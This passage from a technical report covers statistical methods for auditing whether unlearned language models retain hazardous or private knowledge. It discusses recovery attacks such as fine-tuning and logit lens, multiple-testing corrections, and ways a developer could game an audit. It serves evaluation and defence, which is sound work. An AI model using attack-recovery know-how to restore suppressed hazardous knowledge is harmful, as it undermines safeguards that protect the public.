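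The choice of control subject can change the result considerably. The same paper uses three sets of questions: the target subjects, closely related subjects such as virology and college biology, and the rest of MMLU. It attacked an RMU version of Llama-3.1-8B by fine-tuning it on 50 documents from the forget set, with these results:

- Target biology rose from 32.9% to 69.4%.
- Related biology rose from 60.0% to 77.5%.
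- General knowledge went from 64.7% to 64.6%.

Target-specific recovery is 36.6 points with general knowledge as the control and 19.0 with related biology (own calculation). The general-knowledge score rules out a broad repair of the model. Scores on the related subjects probably rose because RMU had suppressed some of that knowledge along with the target, and the attack restored both. Subtracting that rise would then understate the recovery. A related subject is a good control for new learning about biology only if unlearning left it intact.

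The related set is also small, and its scores move in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests it has 40 questions. The RMU model scored 17.5 points below the original model on this set. On the complete virology and college biology exams, which have 310 questions, it scored 60.6% before the attack, only about four points below models that unlearning had barely changed (own calculation). Much of the rise on the small set may therefore be noise. A control subject needs enough questions to give a narrow interval.

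### Comparing methods from the same starting score

Researchers often rank unlearning methods by how much the model's score rises after an attack. A method that lowers the score further during unlearning leaves more room for it to rise, even if the attacked model ends up with no more knowledge than it would under another method.

Xiao and colleagues tested MCU, which directs unlearning towards patterns in the activations that vary little from one text to another. They expected changes there to be harder for an attack to reverse. On held-out cybersecurity questions, adding MCU to an existing method reduced the rise in score after an attack from 17.0 points to 5.7. But the model with MCU started at 25.9%, and the model without it started at 20.2%. The different starting scores account for about half of the apparent improvement, and the lower score after the attack accounts for the rest (own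 calculation).

To correct for this, they saved a copy of each model after every pass through the unlearning data and attacked each one. They then compared copies that had nearly the same accuracy before the attack and a similar loss on ordinary text, so that neither model was much more damaged than the other.

| Subject | Method | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Without MCU | 23.6% | 38.9% |
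| Cybersecurity | With MCU | 23.9% | 32.6% |
| Biology | Without MCU | 23.2% | 29.6% |
| Biology | With MCU | 22.8% | 25.4% |

MCU still did better, by 6.3 points in cybersecurity and 4.2 in biology. The held-out fifth of the data contained only about 41 cybersecurity questions and 29 biology questions, so these differences amount to roughly three questions and one question. MCU also reduced the rise on two other models, although the starting scores were not matched in those comparisons.

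Matching models on their starting score removes one confounder, but the matched models can still differ in what they know, so the comparison with a never-trained model is still needed.

### When a partial result counts as failure

An auditor can treat any detectable amount of recovered knowledge as a failure of unlearning. This rule fits a promise of complete removal, but it is stricter on larger tests. With a guessing rate of 25%, the detection threshold corresponds to knowing about 3% of the answers on a 1,273-question test and about 8% on a 157-question test (own calculation).

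The margin introduced earlier sets an absolute limit instead, which suits hazardous knowledge because the harm depends on what an attacker can learn from the model, regardless of how much more the original model knew.

The third option is to limit the share of the original model's knowledge that an attack may recover. This makes it easier to compare unlearning methods across models, but it allows more leftover knowledge in models that originally knew more. With a 10% limit, an attack could recover about 82 of the 1,273 answers if the original model scored 73.2%, and about 25 if it scored 40% (own calculation).

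The rules can give different verdicts on the same result. Suppose a model scores 27.5% on the 1,273 questions after an attack. It fails the first rule because its score is above the 27.1% threshold. It passes a rule with a 5-point margin because the upper bound on its accuracy is 29.6%. Under a 10% limit on the chance-corrected ratio, it passes if the original model scored 73.2%, which gives a ratio of 5%, but fails if the original scored 40%, which gives 17% (own calculation).

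For a model with public weights, a margin on the average score is best combined with a separate test for each critical fact that allows no recovery. Subject experts have to choose these facts before the audit because the scores cannot show which answers matter most.

A limit on the share should apply to the upper end of the interval, not to the estimate. In Xiao and colleagues' main biology results, the model with MCU scored 26.4% after the attack, compared with 64.0% for the original, so its chance-corrected ratio is about 4%. If a model scored 26.4% on 29 questions marked right or wrong, the upper bound on the ratio would be about 38% (own calculation). Averaging probabilities may narrow the interval somewhat, but a test that short could not show that the share was below 10%.

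## Correcting for many attacks, settings and metrics

An audit that runs four attacks and scores each with nine metrics contains 36 tests. Suppose the model has no knowledge left. If the tests are independent and each has a 5% risk of a false positive, the chance of at least one false finding of recovery is

1 − 0.95³⁶ ≈ 84%

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in a family, the set of tests whose errors the auditor wants to limit together. If a model has nothing to recover, an auditor who runs all 36 tests and reports the most successful one will usually still report recovery. The binomial threshold does not prevent this, because it applies to a single score chosen in advance.

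### Counting the tests

Most of the tests in an audit are easy to overlook. Every attack has settings, such as the learning rate, the layer or the wording of a prompt, and each value tried adds another score. A fine-tuning attack with five learning rates and four saved checkpoints, scored in three ways, produces 60 scores, though the published table may show only one.

In the small 2026 project on Llama-3-8B, the experimenter tried 16 combinations of layer and averaging method on the IDK-AP model and reported the best, a rise from 34.9% to 42.1%. Without correction, the p-value for this rise is about 0.0001. Multiplying by 16 to correct for the number of combinations tried gives 0.0015 (own calculation, treating the two scores as independent), so a lucky choice of setting is unlikely to explain the rise. The logit lens result of Łucki and colleagues is much weaker. The best layer scored 31.8%,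 compared with 29.9% before the attack, and a difference of that size would not be unusual by chance even for one layer chosen in advance.

A choice adds to the number of tests to correct for only if the scores influence it. In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) studied whether patterns in an unlearned model's activations predict how well attacks will work on it. They picked the layer to analyse from the activations alone, so the choice did not favour layers that happened to predict the attack results well.

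Leaving out questions can also bias a score. In one experiment, *Erase or Hide?* (2025), a paper on making unlearning more robust, excludes questions that the unlearned model answered correctly by chance. If an auditor scores only questions that the model got wrong, the score before the attack is necessarily 0%. If the model guesses again after the attack, its score will rise to the guessing rate even though it has recovered nothing.

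### A best score with nothing to recover

Deeb and Roger's control experiment shows how much a search can raise a score. Their model that had never seen the invented birthdays had a highest score of 31.2% after the attack (49 of 157 correct). For one score chosen in advance, the chance of getting at least 49 right by guessing is 4.7%, just below the 5% limit.

In their main experiments, however, Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates, measured accuracy after each of six passes through the training data, and reported the highest value. Assuming they searched the control model in the same way, 31.2% is the best of 36 scores. They also averaged two runs with different held-out questions, so the figure may cover 314 questions rather than 157. The table, calculated for this report, shows results for both question counts and treats the 36 scores as independent.

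| Questions | Chance that one score reaches 31.2% | Chance that the best of 36 does | Typical best of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 157 | 4.7% | 82% | 32.5% |
| 314 | 0.8% | 24% | 30.3% |

A score of 31.2% is slightly below the best score that guessing would typically produce on 157 questions. It is slightly above that level with 314 questions, but the best score from guessing would still be at least as high about a quarter of the time.

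Treating the scores as independent exaggerates the effect of the search, because checkpoints from the same run share many answers. If the six checkpoints in each run always agreed, there would be only six different scores, and the chances of 82% and 24% would fall to 25% and 5%. But picking the best checkpoint separately in each of the two runs before averaging would raise the typical best score on 314 questions to about 31%. The control therefore gives little reason to think that the attack taught the model anything, although a small effect is possible.

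The search also affects their main results. Deeb and Roger chose the learning rate that gave the highest accuracy on the same questions they used for their reported scores, and their uncertainty of ±5.5 points applies to a single score, not to the best of many. If the true accuracy were 63%, the best of 36 independent scores on 314 questions would be about 6 points too high on average (own calculation). This error is small compared with the recoveries they report for knowledge from the original training.

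### Bonferroni and Holm

The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% equally among the tests, so with m tests a finding needs a p-value of at most 0.05 ÷ m. The chance of at least one false finding cannot exceed the sum of the separate risks, so it stays at or below 5% however the tests depend on one another.

Holm's method, like Bonferroni's, keeps the chance of any false rejection to at most 5%, and it rejects at least as many null hypotheses. The auditor sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 ÷ m, the second with 0.05 ÷ (m − 1) and so on, rejecting each null hypothesis until a p-value exceeds its limit. To see why the 5% guarantee holds, suppose k of the null hypotheses are true. When the auditor reaches the first of these, at least k hypotheses remain, including that one, so the limit is at most 0.05 ÷ k. The chance that any of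 the k true nulls has a p-value that small is at most 5%.

The table applies both to invented p-values for five attacks, along with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure for the false-discovery rate.

| Attack | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Orthogonalisation | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
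| Optimised prefix | 0.015 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| Pruning | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| Logit lens | 0.400 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Under Bonferroni, only fine-tuning counts as successful recovery. Holm adds orthogonalisation and the optimised prefix, and Benjamini-Hochberg also adds pruning. Benjamini-Hochberg gives a weaker guarantee than the other two because it limits only the average share of false findings. That may be enough for a researcher listing attacks that deserve more study, but it is less suitable if a single finding would lead the developer to discard the model.

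The effect of a correction depends heavily on the number of questions. With a Bonferroni correction for 36 tests, the threshold on 157 four-choice questions rises from 49 correct answers (31.2%) to 57 (36.3%), and the power to detect a true accuracy of 30% in a single test falls from 40% to 5%. On 1,273 questions, the threshold rises only from 27.1% to 28.8%, and the power falls from 99% to 84% (own calculation).

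Large recoveries remain significant after correction. The rise from 29.9% to 62.4% that Łucki and colleagues obtained by fine-tuning, for example, would still be significant after correcting for a billion tests. But the correction only accounts for chance, so it can't rule out that an attack taught the model the answers.

### Attacks that succeed or fail together

Bonferroni and Holm are stricter than necessary when attacks give similar results. Fine-tuning at two neighbouring learning rates may produce almost the same answers, so the second run adds little chance of a lucky score. Peter Westfall and Stanley Young developed a permutation method that accounts for this similarity by using the largest result across all tests.

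For an example, take the earlier design in which a developer writes 200 invented facts and randomly chooses 100 to teach and then unlearn. The auditor would proceed as follows:

1. Run every attack and, for each one, calculate the gap between the scores on the forgotten facts and the unused facts, divided by its standard error.
2. Record the largest gap.
3. Shuffle the labels "forgotten" and "unused" among the facts, using the same shuffle for every attack, and record the largest gap again.
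4. Repeat the shuffle several thousand times.

The corrected p-value is the share of labellings, including the real one, whose largest gap is at least as big as the observed one. Using the same shuffle for all the attacks preserves the similarity between them. If two attacks always gave the same answers, the second would never change the largest gap, so adding it would not change the corrected p-value.

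If the standardised gaps of 36 attacks have a correlation of 0.8 with one another, a correction that accounts for this correlation requires an individual p-value of about 0.007, compared with 0.0014 under Bonferroni (own calculation, assuming normal scores). Bonferroni would set about the same 0.007 threshold for seven attacks.

### Searching on some questions and confirming on others

An auditor can avoid the correction by splitting the held-out facts into two parts, keeping related questions in the same part. She tries every setting on the first part and tests only the best one on the second. She can run that single test at the 5% level, however many settings she tried on the first part.

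Splitting the questions leaves fewer for the final test. Suppose an auditor searches 36 settings on 405 of the 1,273 WMDP-Bio questions and tests the best one on the other 868. If every setting raises the true accuracy to 30%, the final test has 95% power. If only one setting works and the others leave accuracy at chance, the search picks the working one a little more than half the time, and the overall power falls to about 56%. A Bonferroni correction on all 1,273 questions would detect that setting 84% of the time (own calculation, treating the settings as independent). Splitting is therefore a better choice when many settings work about equally well than when success depends on finding a rare one.

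### Comparing the best with the best

Another approach keeps the search and also runs it on never-trained models. If the auditor takes the best of 36 scores from the unlearned model, she also takes the best of 36 from each never-trained model and ranks the maxima. This accounts for luck, fresh learning and cues in the answer options together. Deeb and Roger's 31.2% is one such maximum, so it is a fairer baseline than 25% for another model's best score.

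An auditor who uses several metrics needs to put them on a common scale. She can subtract each metric's mean across all the models and divide by its standard deviation, then take each model's highest standardized value. The mean and standard deviation must include the unlearned model. Otherwise the procedure treats that model differently from the others, and the rank test is no longer exact.

The method takes a lot of compute, because a test at the 5% level needs 19 never-trained models, and trying 36 settings on each would take 684 attack runs. Running the full search on a single never-trained model is still useful, because it shows roughly how high the best score can go without the knowledge.

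Researchers also use maxima to compare unlearning methods. *Erase or Hide?* reports the highest score on held-out parts of the forget set across two amounts of retraining data and three learning rates, averaged over three runs. Averaging reduces the noise but doesn't remove the upward bias if the maximum is taken within each run first. The comparison is fair only if the methods' scores are about equally noisy, because noisier scores will produce a higher maximum from the same true accuracy.

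### The best of 16 samples

Repeated sampling is a search within a single question. If a model guesses independently with probability c of being right, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct is

chance level for k samples = 1 − (1 − c)ᵏ

A model that guesses at random on four-choice questions has a 99% chance of getting each one right at least once in 16 samples, so it would appear to solve almost the entire test. A best-of-16 score therefore cannot be compared with 25%, the chance rate for a single guess. The problem is smaller for written answers, but an accidental match rate of 0.5% per sample still grows to 8% with 16 samples and 39% with 100.

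Repeated sampling is still useful. *Leak@k* (2025) criticises evaluations that use greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable next token, because they can miss answers that appear in full after enough samples. In its example, the answer begins with a sensitive number, and once the model samples the first digit, the following tokens become much more probable. *Leak@k* also argues that averaging leakage over separate samples hides how quickly the risk grows for someone who keeps asking.

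The best of k answers is the right score when an attacker can check which answer is correct. For example, an attacker who gets 16 candidate access codes can try them all, so one correct code among them is a serious leak. But an attacker who can't check the answers learns nothing from getting all four letters on a multiple-choice biology question. In that case the auditor can score the most common answer, for which the chance of guessing correctly stays at 25%.

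In the small 2026 project that trained an unlearned model with a reward, the model answered about 5% of questions correctly with one attempt and about 30% with 16 attempts before that training. If every question had the same 5% chance, 16 attempts would have yielded about 56% (own calculation), so the successes must have been concentrated in fewer questions. The model may still have known some of those answers, and others may have been easy to guess. Drawing 16 samples from a never-trained model at the same sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random its answers are) would help distinguish remaining knowledge from guessing.

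### Claims that need no correction

The corrections so far protect a developer from a false claim that an attack succeeded. When the developer has to show that the knowledge is gone, the hypotheses become

H₀: at least one attack in the audit reaches an accuracy of p₀ + Δ or more
H₁: every attack in the audit stays below p₀ + Δ

where p₀ is the accuracy without the knowledge and Δ is the margin. The model passes only if the test for each attack rejects at the 5% level. No correction is needed. If one attack really does reach the margin, the model can pass only through an error in that attack's own test, which has a probability of at most 5%. The other tests can only make passing harder. The statistician Roger Berger developed this as the intersection-union test.

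The number of attacks still matters, but adding attacks disadvantages the developer, because the model is less likely to pass every test. With 1,273 questions, a margin of 5 points and a true accuracy of 25%, the model passes each test about 99% of the time, but it would pass all of 36 independent tests about 74% of the time (own calculation).

The two one-sided tests for equivalence follow the same logic, so each can use the full 5%. The same is true of tests that compare the unlearned model with several types of never-trained model. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* suggests a null hypothesis under which the unlearned model matches some model retrained without the forget set, whatever the training procedure. To reject it, an auditor has to find a difference from every such model. If she retrains without the forget set using three batch sizes, she needs all three comparisons to reject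 at 5%, and the result still doesn't cover procedures she did not try.

The guarantee fails if the developer can repeat the audit after a failure. A model whose true accuracy is exactly at the margin has up to a 5% chance of passing one audit, but up to a 14% chance of passing at least one of three independent audits. The chance of a false pass also rises if the developer audits 20 unlearned versions and submits one that passed. The analysis must then correct for the number of versions and attempts. Leaving a strong attack out of the report because it came too close to the margin also invalidates the guarantee.

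### Padding an audit with useless attacks

Correcting for the number of attacks lets a developer hide a real finding. In the table of five attacks, fine-tuning has a p-value of 0.004 and passes the Bonferroni limit of 0.010. If the developer persuades the auditor to add eight attacks that cannot work, the limit for 13 tests is 0.0038 and fine-tuning no longer passes. No attack would pass under Holm or Benjamini-Hochberg either, provided that the new attacks have high p-values. The correction also seems to penalize thorough auditors, since an auditor who tries only one attack gets the most lenient limit.

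One safeguard is to have someone other than the developer choose the family of tests before anyone sees the results. *K-Bench* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether AI agents reveal personal data after unlearning, similarly specified its tests in advance. It divided them into one family for the data to be forgotten and another for the data to be retained, so adding tests of retained data could not weaken the findings about forgetting.

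Fixing the family of attacks in advance does not help if it already includes useless ones. The auditor can instead divide the 5% error rate unequally. If fine-tuning gets 4% and all the other attacks share 1%, fine-tuning's p-value of 0.004 remains significant no matter how many useless attacks are added to the others.

The auditor can fix the order of the attacks in advance, starting with the one expected to be strongest, and test each at the full 5% level until one fails. Any false finding requires wrongly rejecting the first true null in the order, so the overall risk of a false finding stays at 5%. But if the first attack unexpectedly fails, testing ends, even if the next attack would have had a p-value of 0.0001.

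Confirming a result on fresh questions avoids penalizing an auditor for being thorough. She can try as many attacks as she likes and then test the most promising one on new questions at the 5% level. Useless attacks in the search take computing time but do not change the final limit. This method requires unused questions, which may be hard to find for a subject such as hazardous biology.

Reversing the burden of proof removes the incentive to add useless attacks. Such an attack will probably stay below the margin, but that doesn't help the model pass the test for a strong attack.

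### Attacks added one after another

An auditor often cannot say in advance how many attacks there will be, because researchers keep publishing new ones. She can still limit the overall risk by treating the 5% as a budget. If the first attack receives half of it, the second a quarter, the third an eighth and so on, the total never exceeds 5%. The limits shrink quickly, to 2.5%, 1.25% and 0.6%, and to 0.005% for the tenth attack. A slower schedule gives the i-th attack

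5% × 6 ÷ (π² × i²)

which starts at 3.0% and still leaves 0.03% for the tenth.

E-values are another way to accumulate evidence. An e-value is a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It works like the amount returned by a bet of 1 against the null. By Markov's inequality, an e-value has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20 when the null is true, so an e-value of 20 is enough to reject at the 5% level.

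For four-choice questions, an auditor who bets that the model's accuracy is 40% rather than 25% multiplies her stake by 0.40 ÷ 0.25 = 1.6 after each correct answer and by 0.60 ÷ 0.75 = 0.8 after each wrong one. If the model guesses, the average factor is 0.25 × 1.6 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 1, so she expects to gain nothing. After 157 questions with k correct answers, the e-value is

1.6ᵏ × 0.8¹⁵⁷⁻ᵏ

which first reaches 20 at 55 correct answers. The binomial test needs only 49. In return for this loss of power, the auditor may check the e-value after every question and stop as soon as it reaches 20, which would inflate the error rate of an ordinary test.

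E-values are also easy to combine. The average of several e-values is an e-value, even if the attacks use the same questions and give related results, because an average of quantities with means of at most 1 also has a mean of at most 1. Suppose five attacks have e-values of 110, 3, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. Their average is 22.9, which is above the threshold of 20, so the auditor can reject the hypothesis that none of the attacks recovered anything. To name the successful attack, she needs an individual e-value of at least 5 × 20 = 100, which the first attack has.

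When attacks arrive over time, she can replace the equal weights with weights fixed in advance that total at most 1, such as a half, a quarter and an eighth. The weighted sum can then only grow as new attacks arrive, and under the null the chance that it ever reaches 20 is still at most 5%. Useless attacks can dilute an ordinary average, as they dilute Bonferroni, but with fixed weights they cannot reduce the contribution of an attack already tested.

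Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, used such bets to decide whether to adopt a new way of calculating a language model's confidence in its answers. They averaged the results of five bet sizes on the same data and, with H candidates, required an e-value of H ÷ 0.05. Across 47,400 splits of their data, they adopted a real improvement 43% of the time with betting, compared with 15% with another method that makes few assumptions about the data. An audit could use the same calculation to compare an unlearned model's scores with a baseline, question by question, although the study does not concern unlearning.

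An auditor who uses earlier results to design a new attack needs fresh questions to test it, even when using budgets or e-values. If the questions are reused, answers can leak into the new prompt, as in any search guided by scores, and invalidate the new p-value or e-value. E-values from separate sets of fresh questions can be multiplied, which makes evidence grow faster than averaging does.

### What recent studies correct for

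Recent unlearning studies often correct for only some of the comparisons they try. Yu and colleagues have one of the more complete protocols. Their agent can reveal a secret in six places, including its reasoning, the results returned by its tools and its final answer, and they count a query as a leak if the secret appears in any of them. This replaces six possible tests with one, as long as the baseline uses the same rule. If a clean agent produced an accidental match 1% of the time in each place, its rate across all six could be almost 6%.

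They then compare each unlearning method with no intervention and apply Benjamini-Hochberg at 5% within each of their two families. Their null hypothesis is that the method makes no difference, so the correction mainly guards against crediting a method that does not work. It also makes "measured failure" verdicts more common, because that category includes methods whose effect is too small to be significant. They calculate that 600 queries give more than 95% power to detect a 30% relative fall in leakage, but this assumes an uncorrected 5% significance level. Power after correction will be lower, and they tested the 20 published methods with only 200 queries each.

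Yu and colleagues also fixed their queries in advance rather than adapting them to the agent's replies. This limits the number of tests, but they note that an adaptive attacker might extract more. Fixed queries can therefore miss knowledge that a longer search would find.

Peleg and colleagues compare nine measures of a model's activations with the success of four attacks, giving 36 correlations. They apply the Benjamini-Hochberg correction separately for each attack. If none of the measures predicted anything, the chance of a false finding could still be about 5% per attack, or up to 19% across four independent attacks (own calculation). For one attack that places examples in the prompt, the strongest correlation is −0.51, which would survive even a Bonferroni correction for all 36 tests. But this correlation is based on about 45 unlearned models, which come from only three original models,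 three subjects and five methods. Results that share a model or a subject are probably related, and correcting for the number of tests doesn't account for that.

Peleg and colleagues' first experiment tests whether the nine measures can distinguish a subject that models know, Harry Potter, from TOFU's invented authors. For each measure, they use the layer that separates the two best, but the correction does not account for this search. They acknowledge that the search inflates the effect size, and it may also affect the p-values. With ten models, their test gives its lowest possible p-value, 0.002, whenever all ten differences point the same way. Such agreement is much easier to obtain if the search favours layers where the difference has the expected direction. A fixed layer, four fifths of the way through each model, separates the subjects about as well, which is better evidence.

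*Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* applies a Bonferroni correction to comparisons between the original, fine-tuned and unlearned models within each metric. With 13 metrics, two languages and two sets of texts, there are 52 groups of comparisons. Correcting within each group would not account for picking the most striking result across all 52. This matters little for the paper's main result, because unlearning lowered similarity scores on the forget set from nearly 1 to about 0.2 or 0.3. It would matter for a claim that one aspect of an author's style had survived unlearning, if the difference was small and the aspect was chosen after seeing the scores.
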